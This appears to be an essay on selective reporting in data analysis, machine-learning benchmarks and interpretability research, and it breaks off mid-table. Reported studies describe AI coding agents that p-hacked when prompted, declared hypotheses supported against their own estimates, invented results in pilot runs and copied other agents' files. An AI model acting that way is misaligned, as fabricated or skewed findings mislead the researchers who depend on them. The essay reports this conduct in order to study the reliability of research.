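Another agent checked each of the 160 headline findings before review and corrected the standard errors where necessary. A different company's model then read a summary of each analysis and judged whether the analysis contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160, or 86 per cent. Three people with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field also judged each of 40 analyses from similar summaries, without knowing that an AI had produced them. A majority of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40.

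The AI reviewer and the human majority agreed on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70 per cent. If the AI passed 86 per cent and the humans independently passed 78 per cent, they would still agree about 70 per cent of the time (0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22). Miao and colleagues prefer a statistic designed for cases where most items pass, and it indicates moderate agreement. The reviews show at least that most of the summaries contained no obvious flaw, but they are weaker evidence that the analyses were sound.

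Pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing personas, so a reader can infer almost nothing from a pass about which belief the agent started with. A reviewer also could not have seen that the agent had chosen the analysis from among 100.

Reviewers who see the whole log can do better. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses and had an AI auditor read the full transcript of each. They used four language models and three datasets, including one on football referees that 29 human teams had already analysed. They kept the quantity to estimate fixed and varied the instructions. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible, some that it was plausible, and some got neutral wording. Others were told to look for supporting analyses within conventional practice, or were explicitly encouraged to p-hack.

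The auditor rejected 23 per cent of the runs with neutral wording and 57 per cent of those with encouragement to p-hack, so 43 per cent of the encouraged runs passed. If a reader knew that a run had one of these two instructions but not which, the likelihood ratio in favour of the p-hacking instruction would be about 2.5 for a rejection and 0.56 for a pass. Part of the difference in rejection rates may arise because an auditor with the whole transcript might also see the instruction.

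The audit was also necessary because, in pilot runs, some agents confidently reported results they had invented, and others repeated the published findings on referees instead of analysing the data.

### A stated belief and an explicit instruction

In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, agents encouraged to p-hack declared the hypothesis supported more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Telling agents the hypothesis was plausible rather than implausible made a modest difference by comparison. Miao and colleagues describe a similar pattern in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, by Samuel Asher and colleagues (2026). Explicit prompting could overcome agents' usual restraint and make them inflate estimates, while ordinary or directional wording produced only modest shifts.

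In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found even less effect from belief alone. They gave the immigration data to two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each agent 20 times per prompt. One prompt told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favoured tougher immigration laws. This changed which countries and statistical models the agents used, but for both agents the average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the stated belief.

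This seems to conflict with the gap that Miao and colleagues found in data from the same survey. The discrepancy may be partly because Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt, which should produce a smaller difference. Alizadeh and colleagues also averaged all the models in a run, so their figure would not reflect any bias in the choice of a headline result. The two studies also used different language models.

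The agents' working routine may matter more than any of these. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents wrote a research design before they analysed anything, while the agents with opposing personas had to return to the data ten times and showed almost no gap between them on the first visit. If the routine does matter more, a belief may do little harm unless the analyst looks at the results repeatedly. An experiment that varied only the number of rounds could test this.

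### Choosing an analysis and choosing a verdict

An analyst chooses what to measure, which countries to include and which statistical model to fit. She then reaches a verdict on whether the resulting estimates support the hypothesis. Alizadeh and colleagues argue that bias can enter the choice of analysis or the verdict without entering the other. Without a verdict rule, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant, two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same six estimates.

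To separate the two, they used a third prompt telling agents to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". The hypothesis was that immigration reduces support for social policy, so negative estimates count in its favour.

| | Neutral prompt | Confirmatory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: estimates negative and significant | 18.7% | 26.0% |
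| Claude Code: runs declaring support | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex: estimates negative and significant | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Codex: runs declaring support | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's verdicts changed almost completely between the neutral and confirmatory prompts, although its estimates did not change detectably. If the hypothesis is false and these data are typical of what a false hypothesis produces, a report from Claude Code that the data support the hypothesis has a likelihood ratio of at most 10 under the neutral prompt and 1.1 under the confirmatory one. Both figures are rough because there were only 20 runs per prompt.

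The table includes the estimates from every model an agent ran, so it doesn't change if an agent fits 50 models and bases its conclusion on the five most favourable. Some of the bias that Alizadeh and colleagues attribute to interpretation may therefore be ordinary selective reporting, which the prompt asked for. If a report gives every estimate, a reader can ignore the agent's conclusion and apply her own rule. If it gives only the estimates behind the conclusion, she still has to discount them.

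Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated how the agent would decide whether the hypothesis was supported. Under the confirmatory prompt, eight of 20 did, and at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule declared support.

But the lack of a written rule can't be the whole explanation. In the reported counts, 18 of the 20 runs declared support and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must also have declared support. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. A written rule therefore did little to stop the agent from declaring support once it had a reason to do so. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with ten under the neutral prompt. One run accepted a p-value of 0.10. Another declared support because 16 of its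 18 main estimates were negative. If there were no effect, at least 16 of 18 independent estimates would be negative less than once in a thousand times, but these estimates came from the same survey and would tend to err in the same direction.

Human analysts' conclusions can also differ from what their estimates support. Alizadeh and colleagues note that in the immigration experiment with human teams, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

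### Why 150 agents are not 150 scientists

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents a decade of trading records for a large American stock-market fund. Each agent tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed, such as whether trading volume had grown. The design followed a study in which 164 human teams tested six similar hypotheses.

The agents disagreed, often because of a single choice. Those who measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by about 6.1 per cent a year, while those who counted shares found that it fell by 4.6 per cent. Both can be true if the price per share rose. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95 per cent of the variation in the agents' estimates of the trend in volume. Other disagreements were harder to explain as answers to different questions. Among agents who used autocorrelation (how far one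 price movement predicts the next) to measure market efficiency, the median trend was positive if they ignored the sign of the correlation and negative if they kept it.

An agent's choices depended heavily on the model it ran on. To measure efficiency, 87 per cent of the agents running Anthropic's Sonnet model used autocorrelation, while every agent running Anthropic's Opus model used a variance ratio. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 Codex agents, 34 measured volume in shares. Someone who had used only Codex would have seen near-unanimous agreement that volume was falling, and might have thought the finding was robust when the agreement came from a shared choice of measure.

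The effect of shared habits is easy to underestimate. If n analysts' estimates are equally variable and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With ρ = 0.2, 150 agents are worth 4.9 independent analysts, and no number of agents can be worth more than five. Choices that every agent makes are worse still, because they don't show up in the spread at all. All 150 agents fitted a trend line to the data, and none used the method based on relative changes that 58 per cent of the human teams had chosen. Gao and Xiao think the wording of the task may have contributed, since it asked for an average change per year.

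Discussion among the agents didn't correct these habits. After written reviews from other AI agents, 42 per cent of the agents changed their measure, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. Gao and Xiao then showed each agent the five highest-rated reports. Estimates within some families of measures converged sharply, mostly through imitation. Among agents measuring volume, 87 per cent of those using dollars switched to shares, and 68 per cent of those using shares switched to dollars. In earlier trial runs, agents that could reach one another's files had found and copied them.

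Fifty runs of one model have far more in common than 50 economists do, so the number of runs is a poor guide to how many independent opinions went into a result. Agreement among human teams should also count for somewhat less, because people share training and copy successful papers.

### What a persona leaves out

A persona is a paragraph of text describing a researcher's view, and the model produces the kind of analysis it associates with someone who holds that view. A human researcher may have held the view for 20 years, read the literature with it in mind, and have a career that depends on it, whereas the model has no stake in the result. The model might exaggerate the bias of real researchers by acting out a stereotype, or understate it because its developers trained it to be careful.

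Agents may also have information that the human teams lacked. The teams in the immigration experiment started work in 2018, before anyone had published an account of which choices led to which estimates. A language model may have been trained on such accounts, and Alizadeh and colleagues' agents could search the web. An agent that picks the flow measure could therefore be drawing on published findings. The result with shuffled data is better evidence about bias in the search itself, because no published account could have shown an agent which analyses of those data would suit its persona.

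That experiment shows one way a belief can shape results without anyone intending it. Whether people do the same still has to be tested. Borjas and Breznau suggested that a busy researcher may stop looking once the data seem to confirm an appealing story. The agents with personas could not have stopped early, since they all had to fit 100 models before choosing.

Findings about the data apply to human researchers more easily than findings about the AI analyst. For example, reviewers accepted analyses of the immigration survey that gave opposite results, and a person could run the same analyses.

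### Mapping the analyses a paper could have reported

Agents can therefore help a reader, even if they are poor models of human researchers, by listing the analyses that a paper's researchers could have run. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration data that had passed AI review, for about $100. They propose comparing any published result with such a collection by calculating an m-value, which is twice the share of collected analyses with results at least as extreme in the same direction. Unlike a p-value, an m-value takes the data as given and measures how unusual the reported analysis is.

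The middle 95 per cent of the collection had z-values from −5.3 to 2.9. Measured in effect size, this range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. Of 897 results from the human teams, 13.5 per cent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 per cent expected if the teams had drawn at random from the same collection. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

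Other explanations seem at least as likely. An AI reviser corrected standard errors in the agents' analyses but not in the human ones, and a team that understates its standard errors will get extreme z-statistics even if it doesn't select its results. People also use methods that agents neglect, as the finance experiment showed, so human results can look unusual because the agents' analyses don't include those methods, and an unusual analysis may even be the best one.

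Gao and Xiao use AI agents to list the possible analysis choices directly instead of collecting them from many runs. One agent reads a paper's data and code and proposes alternative analyses. A second rejects invalid ones before anyone has seen an estimate, a third runs the rest, and a fourth checks the code. This produces the list of reasonable analyses that Coker and colleagues' hacking interval requires, though people can still dispute what belongs on it.

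Gao and Xiao applied the method to ten published papers from a management journal, only five of which they had chosen at random, at a median cost of $56 per paper. For each paper, they calculated the share of alternatives that gave an effect in the published direction with p < 0.05. This share ranged from zero in two papers to 78 per cent for one outcome in another. The alternatives usually matched the published direction more often than they reached significance. In one paper, all 216 alternatives matched the direction, but only 30 per cent were also significant.

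Such a map helps a reader infer the procedure. Suppose 10 per cent of researchers try up to ten specifications until one supports their hypothesis, and the rest run only one. If 9 per cent of the defensible specifications support the hypothesis, as in one of the ten papers, a researcher who draws one at random will find support 9 per cent of the time. A researcher who tries up to ten will find it 61 per cent of the time. A supportive result then raises the probability that the researcher searched from 10 to 43 per cent. If 78 per cent of the specifications support the hypothesis, the probability rises only to 12 per cent. The 43 per cent would be too high if the researcher had followed the usual method in their field and that method was among the 9 per cent.

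## Machine-learning papers: seeds, baselines and benchmark scores

A machine-learning paper typically claims that a new method works better than an older one. The evidence is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. The older method's score on the same benchmark is the baseline. Repeating such an experiment often takes little more than computing time, so researchers can search for a good result almost as freely as the AI agents that fitted 100 models to one dataset.

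### From training to a published score

Suppose a team has a new way of training a language model to solve mathematics problems. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed determines these chance outcomes, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce slightly different models. The team also chooses hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each training step, usually after trying several combinations. During training, the team saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and later picks one.

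To evaluate the model, the team writes a prompt and sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. It then runs the benchmark and calculates a metric, such as the share of problems solved on the first attempt. Finally, the team evaluates the baseline, making most of the same choices but with less reason to want a high score.

At every step, the team can look at a score before it decides:

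| Step | What the team can choose after seeing scores |
|---|---|
| Training | Seed, hyperparameters, checkpoint |
| Evaluation | Prompt, temperature, software |
| Comparison | Which baseline to use, and how much effort to spend on tuning it |
| Reporting | Benchmarks and metrics |

Choosing by score is often right, since nobody wants a badly tuned model. The standard safeguard is to divide the problems into a validation set and a test set. The team makes all its choices using the validation set, then runs the chosen model on the test set once and reports that score. Luck on the validation problems doesn't carry over to the test problems, so the final score is a fair estimate for the chosen model. The safeguard fails if the team changes something after seeing a disappointing test score, because the test set has then become a second validation set.

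### Contamination, cherry-picking and misreporting

Contamination means that information from the test has influenced the model. The crudest form is training on the test questions, which can happen by accident when a team collects training text from the web. A model can also learn from paraphrases of the questions, or from text written by another model that was trained on the questions. Even a team that keeps the questions out of its training data may copy hyperparameters that earlier researchers chose because those settings scored well on the same test.

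Cherry-picking benchmark scores is a form of p-hacking. A team might report only its best-scoring seed, or only the prompt or benchmark subset on which its method wins. It can get a similar effect by choosing a weak baseline or by tuning a strong one carelessly.

Misreporting covers false or misleading descriptions of what the team did and found. Examples are reporting the result of a single run without a measure of uncertainty, understating a model's size, and claiming that a model can "reason" because it did well on one narrow test.

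These problems need different checks. Rerunning a test with new seeds will expose a lucky run but not contamination, because a model that has memorised the questions will do well every time. Detecting contamination takes new questions, and to show that a baseline was poor, someone has to build a better one. All these practices can inflate a score, but listing them doesn't show how often they do.

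### The best of 27 equal variants

Cherry-picking among runs is the easiest of these practices to quantify. Suppose a team tests N variants of a model that are all equally good, so their scores differ only by chance, and reports the highest. If F(x) is the probability that a single score falls below x, all N scores fall below x with probability F(x)ᴺ. The expected best score then exceeds the average score by

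∫ (F(x) − F(x)ᴺ) dx

which is positive whenever the scores vary at all and N is at least 2. For scores that follow a bell curve, it comes to the following:

| Number of variants | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The excess rises quickly at first and then slowly, so ten variants already give three-quarters of the advantage of 27. The size of the standard deviation matters more. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.2 points, the best of 27 gains only 0.4 points, but if it is 5 points, the best of 27 gains 10.

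The same table shows how unequal effort biases a comparison. If a team tries 27 versions of its own method and one of an equally good baseline, its method will appear to win by two standard deviations on average. If it tries five versions of the baseline, the expected gap falls to 0.84. A separate test set removes the part of the gap due to lucky scores, but not the part due to better settings, because the team searched less for good baseline settings.

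### A public leaderboard

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each system, and AI companies advertise high positions on the resulting leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the site of letting a few companies privately test many variants of a model and publish only the best variant's score.

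"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted private variants on Chatbot Arena by collecting 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. The paper attributed 27 variants to Meta, all tested in the month before Meta released its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. Variants on the site's separate image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The paper found no private variants from academic laboratories.

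Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so their count shows that Meta could select among them but not how much it gained. To estimate the possible gain, they submitted two identical copies of one of their models under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other companies or laboratories could fit in that gap on the leaderboard.

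The two scores had margins of error of about 21 points. If these are the usual 95 per cent intervals, each score has a standard deviation of about 11, and two identical models will differ by 17 points or more about 27 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore demonstrates ordinary noise, but noise alone is enough for selection to inflate a score. The best of 27 identical models would be expected to score 22 points above their true level.

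LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two intervals overlap and puts the effect of selection at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That estimate is reasonable for variants that are equally good and have that many votes. On this kind of scale, 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, and the score of a model that wins half its battles has a standard deviation of about 347/√n after n votes. This is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes, so the best of 50 identical models would gain about 14.

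Singh and colleagues had reported much larger gains from a simulation in which the variants differed in quality. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but their main text gives about 50 points from 20. These figures are inconsistent, since testing more variants cannot reduce the gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that appears to come from the operators, objects that the size of the gain depends entirely on how much the simulated variants were allowed to differ. It adds that the simulation does not separate finding a better variant from finding a lucky one, and that benchmarks are partly meant to help companies find their best model.

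The distinction is sound, and we can calculate both parts. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the votes add noise with a standard deviation of 11. The observed scores will have a standard deviation of about 23, and the winner will score about 46 points above the average variant. About 35 of those points come from a better model and 11 from luck. The luck disappears as new votes come in after release, if the site gives them enough weight. Three-fifths of the luck remains if the site adds 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones, and none remains if it counts only the new votes.

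Selection can still mislead a reader about the other 35 points, which measure how well a variant pleases the people who vote on this website. A company with many variants can pick the one that those voters like best without improving its model for anyone else. Singh and colleagues tested for this specialisation by training three versions of a model with different shares of data from the site. As the share rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate against a rival on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, slipped from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. The site's operators replied that ArenaHard does not represent the live leaderboard, because it uses an AI judge and a fixed list of questions. That limits what we can infer about leaderboard scores from the ArenaHard result, but it doesn't explain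 why the MMLU score didn't improve.

The Llama 4 release also had a simpler problem, which was that the version Meta entered was not the publicly available one. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the version it entered to appeal to human voters. They then added the publicly available version to the site. A reader who assumed that the first score belonged to the downloadable model would have been wrong, regardless of how many votes the score was based on.

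Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the operators were defending their own site. They also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues describe it as an unstated privilege of a few companies. The operators say that they published their policy in March 2024, that any company may submit as many variants as the site can handle, and that they tested nine unreleased models for Cohere.

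The site still allows private testing but has since changed how it labels the results. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, companies may test several variants before a release and may withdraw them. If a company releases a model that it tested anonymously, the site marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived. Waiting for new votes deals with lucky scores, but the label doesn't show how many variants the company tried, which readers would need to know to judge how closely the winner might have been fitted to the site's voters.

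### Run-to-run noise

The leaderboard has thousands of votes for each model, but many published comparisons use far less data. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) examined claims that new training methods had improved small language models at mathematics. A popular test for such claims is AIME'24, the 2024 edition of an American mathematics competition, which has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

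One paper ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to choose a model's words. On AIME'24, scores for the same model varied by up to 15 percentage points. Changing the temperature also moved average scores by up to 15 points, and running one model on different computers moved them by up to 8. Another model scored 22.2 per cent with one standard evaluation package and 17.7 per cent with a second.

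These differences are large compared with the gains that the papers claimed. R1-Distill, a small model from DeepSeek, was one of the models that researchers most often tried to improve. Over ten runs on AIME'24, it averaged 28.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. We would expect the best of ten such runs to score about 36 per cent, an apparent gain of more than 7 points with no change to the model.

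The original papers also handled this noise differently, with some averaging 64 attempts at each problem and others using a single attempt. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore retested the models under common conditions, with ten seeds each for the smaller tests. They included AIME'25, the following year's competition, to check whether the gains extended to newer problems. The table gives the average gain of five of the methods over the model each team started from.

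| Method | Type of training | Gain on AIME'24 | Gain on AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero (7B) | Reinforcement learning | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning | +18.2 | +18.7 |

(Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on worked solutions, in this case written by a larger model.)

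The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent on several tests, but these mostly vanished when the models were run again, as we would expect if the original scores had benefited from luck or favourable settings. LIMR's gain of 10 points on AIME'24, however, held up across ten new seeds, so a lucky run can't account for it, but the model showed no gain on the next year's problems.

Part of that drop may be due to the difficulty of AIME'25, on which LIMR's starting model scored only 8.7 per cent, compared with 20.7 on AIME'24. But if LIMR had improved both scores by the same proportion, it would have gained about 4 points on AIME'25 instead of losing one. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting. The training data may have contained something close to the 2024 problems, or the researchers may have kept the training choices that did well on them. The scores alone aren't enough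 to tell these explanations apart.

DeepScaleR and OpenThinker passed both checks, so the results do not justify dismissing the whole literature. They also concern small models from early 2025 and a few very short tests. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviations were mostly below 2 points.

The study understates the noise in one respect, because it changed the seed only when finished models answered the problems. It did not retrain the models with different seeds, so it could not measure how much DeepScaleR's gain would vary between training runs. A claim about a training method, rather than one particular model, depends on that variation too.

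### Weak baselines

A carefully averaged gain is still misleading if the baseline was poor. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, studied this problem in a field where speed matters more than accuracy on a test. Physicists and engineers describe moving fluids with partial differential equations, which computers solve approximately using methods that mathematicians have refined for decades. Many papers claim that neural networks can solve them much faster.

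McGreivy and Hakim judged each comparison by two rules. The two methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal runtime, and the standard method must be an efficient one for that equation. A comparison that breaks the first rule could show that a standard method is many times faster than itself, because any standard method runs faster when it is allowed to be less accurate.

They found 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, and judged that 60 of them (79 per cent) had broken at least one rule. They then used stronger baselines to repeat the comparisons from ten articles. In seven, the standard method beat the neural network. One network went from 24 times faster than the baseline to 10 times slower, and another from about 1,000 times faster to 7 times faster.

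For the seven-out-of-ten figure, McGreivy and Hakim concentrated on highly cited articles and on equations they could handle easily, so it is not an estimate for the whole literature. The 79 per cent covers every article they found, but it depends on their judgement of which standard methods are efficient. They are specialists in such methods and gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. Researchers can also choose a weak baseline without wanting to favour their own method. McGreivy and Hakim note that many machine-learning researchers lack the expertise to choose a strong one, and that even specialists can find it hard to predict which method will be fastest.

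They also looked for selective reporting in 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which are well known to be slower than standard methods on these problems. Only 8 per cent of those articles mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80 per cent of the 76 that claimed a win. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because an article could enter the group of 76 only if it compared speeds somewhere. Seven of the 60 articles on slower solvers compared speeds, and five of those seven (71 per cent) did so in the abstract. The lack of any speed comparison in the other 53 is more informative. When a paper on a new solver reports its accuracy but not its speed, a reader has good reason to suspect that the solver is slow.

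### Judging a gain without p-values

The caliper test and the p-curve need a large collection of test statistics or p-values, and machine-learning papers seldom report either. The field also has no common threshold like 1.96 at which to look for a jump. Researchers usually hope to beat the best published score, which differs between benchmarks and changes every few months.

A correctly calculated p-value may not show whether a new method is better than the baseline. Suppose a new model solves 82 per cent of 10,000 test problems and the baseline solves 80 per cent. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the difference has a z of 3.6 and a p-value of about 0.0003. This test compares two trained models and ignores variation between training runs. If each model's score varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard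 deviation of 2.1 points, so a 2-point gap would be unremarkable even if the methods were equally good.

A more useful comparison is between the gain and the variation from run to run. Take a reported gain of 6 points on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 for each run:

- If each score comes from a single run that nobody selected, the difference has a standard deviation of 6.8, so a gain of 6 points is well within the noise.
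- If the team reported the best of ten runs for its own method and a typical run for the baseline, we would expect a gap of 7.4 points with no improvement at all.
- If each score is an average of ten runs, the difference has a standard deviation of 2.1, and 6 points is good evidence of an improvement on those problems.

The reader therefore needs to know how many runs the score is based on and whether it is an average or a maximum. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend doing at least ten runs on small tests and reporting the standard deviation with the average. If a paper doesn't give a standard deviation, a reader can sometimes use one from another paper that tested a similar model on the same benchmark.

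Averaging over seeds can't remove all the noise in a score, because it doesn't add problems to the test. For a model that solves 28.7 per cent of problems on average, a score on 30 randomly chosen problems has a standard deviation of 8.3 points. Seeds alone would give 4.8 points and the choice of problems alone 6.7 (the squares add, not the values themselves). Averaging over many seeds removes the 4.8 and leaves the 6.7. Some of the remainder cancels when two models answer the same problems, but a model that happens to do better on those 30 will keep its advantage however many times the test is run.

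A reader can also check how many settings the team tried for its own method and for the baseline, and whether it ran the baseline itself or copied an old score from another paper. If the paper doesn't report this, a gain of one or two standard deviations could easily come from unequal tuning. Much larger gains are hard to get by choosing among runs, as a z of 4 was hard to get from the best of five attempts, but a weak baseline can produce them, like the one that made a slower method seem 24 times faster. McGreivy and Hakim found that articles with weak baselines tended to report larger improvements, so a reader who sees an enormous gain should check the description of the baseline first.

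Results on benchmarks released after the paper are the best evidence, because the researchers could not have based any choices on them. They are especially convincing when someone else ran both the new method and the baseline.

### Do shared benchmarks correct the errors?

Many machine-learning researchers would say that their field doesn't need this caution, because everyone uses the same benchmarks, many teams release their code and models, and other people start using a promising method within weeks. If the method doesn't work, they should soon find out and drop it, whereas a false finding in psychology might survive for decades because nobody repeats the experiment.

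Hochlehnert and colleagues tested dozens of models under common conditions within months, which was possible only because the developers had released them. The tests gave DeepScaleR and OpenThinker stronger support than their own developers could have provided.

However, McGreivy and Hakim listed their 76 articles in order of citations, and the most cited show no sign of having sounder comparisons than the rest. If reuse reliably removed false claims, the papers that other researchers rely on most should have the soundest comparisons. Nine of the ten most cited articles had weak baselines, as did 51 of the other 66, or 77 per cent. Ten articles are too few to show that popular papers are worse. Citations are also an imperfect measure of use, since people sometimes cite papers to criticise them.

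One reason may be that using a method tests whether it works, but not whether it beats a well-chosen alternative. An engineer who replaces a slow standard solver with a neural network will see her simulations speed up, as the paper promised. Unless she also tries another standard solver, she won't learn that it would have been faster still. Even so, a method can deserve some of its popularity. The most cited article on the list claimed a speed-up of about 1,000 times, which shrank to 7 against a stronger baseline, but its method was still faster.

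Shared benchmarks also create a selection effect. If 100 teams test equally good methods on the same questions, and each runs its experiment once and reports it honestly, the top score will still be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. The selection happens because readers tend to notice only the team in first place. Running the winning method again with new seeds would remove that excess, but not the effect of researchers keeping, over years, whatever raised scores on the same questions. Only new questions can reveal that effect.

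## Interpretability papers: how selection enters and how to test for it

Interpretability research studies the calculations inside a model to explain how it does a task. A typical paper claims that part of a language model represents a concept, such as French text, or performs a step, such as working out which of two people in a story received a gift. Most of these claims have no standard test, so the authors usually choose both the question and how to check the answer.

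When a language model reads text, it calculates a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person could name. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

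x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, written as a list of numbers as long as x, and each z measures how active the corresponding entry is. Training brings the sum close to x while keeping nearly all the z's at zero. The autoencoder's encoder calculates the z's, and its decoder stores the directions. Researchers hope that each entry will be a feature, and they label it by reading the passages where it is most active.

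A circuit is a set of network components and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it and seeing how the output changes. Ablating a component means replacing its activation with zero, its average or its value on a different prompt. A faithfulness score measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

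### What an author can choose after looking

An author who has seen some results can still choose:

- the behaviour, by looking for circuits behind ten behaviours and writing up the clearest
- the prompts, by dropping wordings on which the explanation fails
- the features to show in the paper
- the ablation method
- the threshold, meaning how large an effect a component needs to enter the circuit
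- the metric, such as the model's average preference for the right answer or the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model agree

With three ablation methods, four thresholds and three metrics, a researcher can already compute 36 faithfulness scores for one behaviour. Few of these choices have a standard setting, so readers are unlikely to notice an unusual one.

Examples of features are especially easy to cherry-pick. If only 1 per cent of 16,000 features had a clear meaning, an author would still have 160 good ones to choose from. A figure showing six of them would look the same if all 16,000 were clear. Six features drawn at random would be much more informative.

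### The best of 16,000 features

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents sarcasm. She labels 100 sentences as sarcastic or sincere, runs them through the model and calculates the correlation between the label and each of 16,000 features. If a feature has nothing to do with sarcasm, its correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√100, or 0.1. The largest of 16,000 independent correlations, ignoring the sign, is typically about four standard deviations from zero. The best feature will therefore have a correlation of about 0.4 even if no feature is related to sarcasm.

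A correlation of 0.4 in 100 examples has a p-value of about 0.00004, which would be very strong evidence if the researcher had tested only one feature. But among 16,000 unrelated features, we would expect an average of 0.6 to correlate at least this strongly by chance.

The calculation assumes that the features are independent. Real features overlap, but this makes little difference, since the best of only 1,600 independent features would reach about 0.35. Dependence between the examples matters much more. If the 100 sentences came from ten authors, and both the label and the features depended only on the author, she would effectively have ten examples, and the best of 16,000 features would have a correlation above 0.9.

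To remove the effect of selection, she can label another 100 sentences and test only the winning feature. If the feature is unrelated to sarcasm, its expected correlation on the new sentences is zero, and the chance of a correlation above 0.2 is about 2 per cent. If the true correlation is 0.4, that chance is 98 per cent. A result above 0.2 therefore has a likelihood ratio of more than 40, however many features she searched in the first round.

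New examples are usually easy to get in interpretability research, which makes a p-value just under 0.05 more suspicious than it would be in medicine. Honest, well-powered studies seldom produce such values in any field, as the p-curve showed. Suppose a team gets p = 0.03 from 100 prompts, which is a z of about 2.2. If the effect is as large as it appears, 1,000 prompts would give a z of about 7. A reader could reasonably ask why the team stopped at 100, or whether it ran the larger test and didn't report it. The suspicion is weaker when each example needs an expert's label or a newly trained model.

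Very small p-values can mislead too, because tokens from the same text are not independent. Suppose a researcher collects 200 tokens from each of 50 answers and looks for activations that predict whether the answer is correct. If activations within an answer have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for correlated analysts gives about 480 independent observations instead of 10,000. Correcting for this would reduce a z of 5 calculated from all the tokens to about 1.1. Averaging the activations within each answer before testing avoids the problem.

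### How much circuits change

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much a circuit depends on the prompts and methods used to find it. They looked for circuits behind three much-studied behaviours: naming the person who receives something, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. They used GPT-2 small, an early language model popular in circuit research, and two one-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 20 connections each that share ten would have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33.

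In one test, they drew 100 samples, with replacement, from the same set of prompts and used each sample to search for a circuit. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing 72 per cent of their connections. The table gives the overlap for each case, followed by the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

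| Behaviour | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
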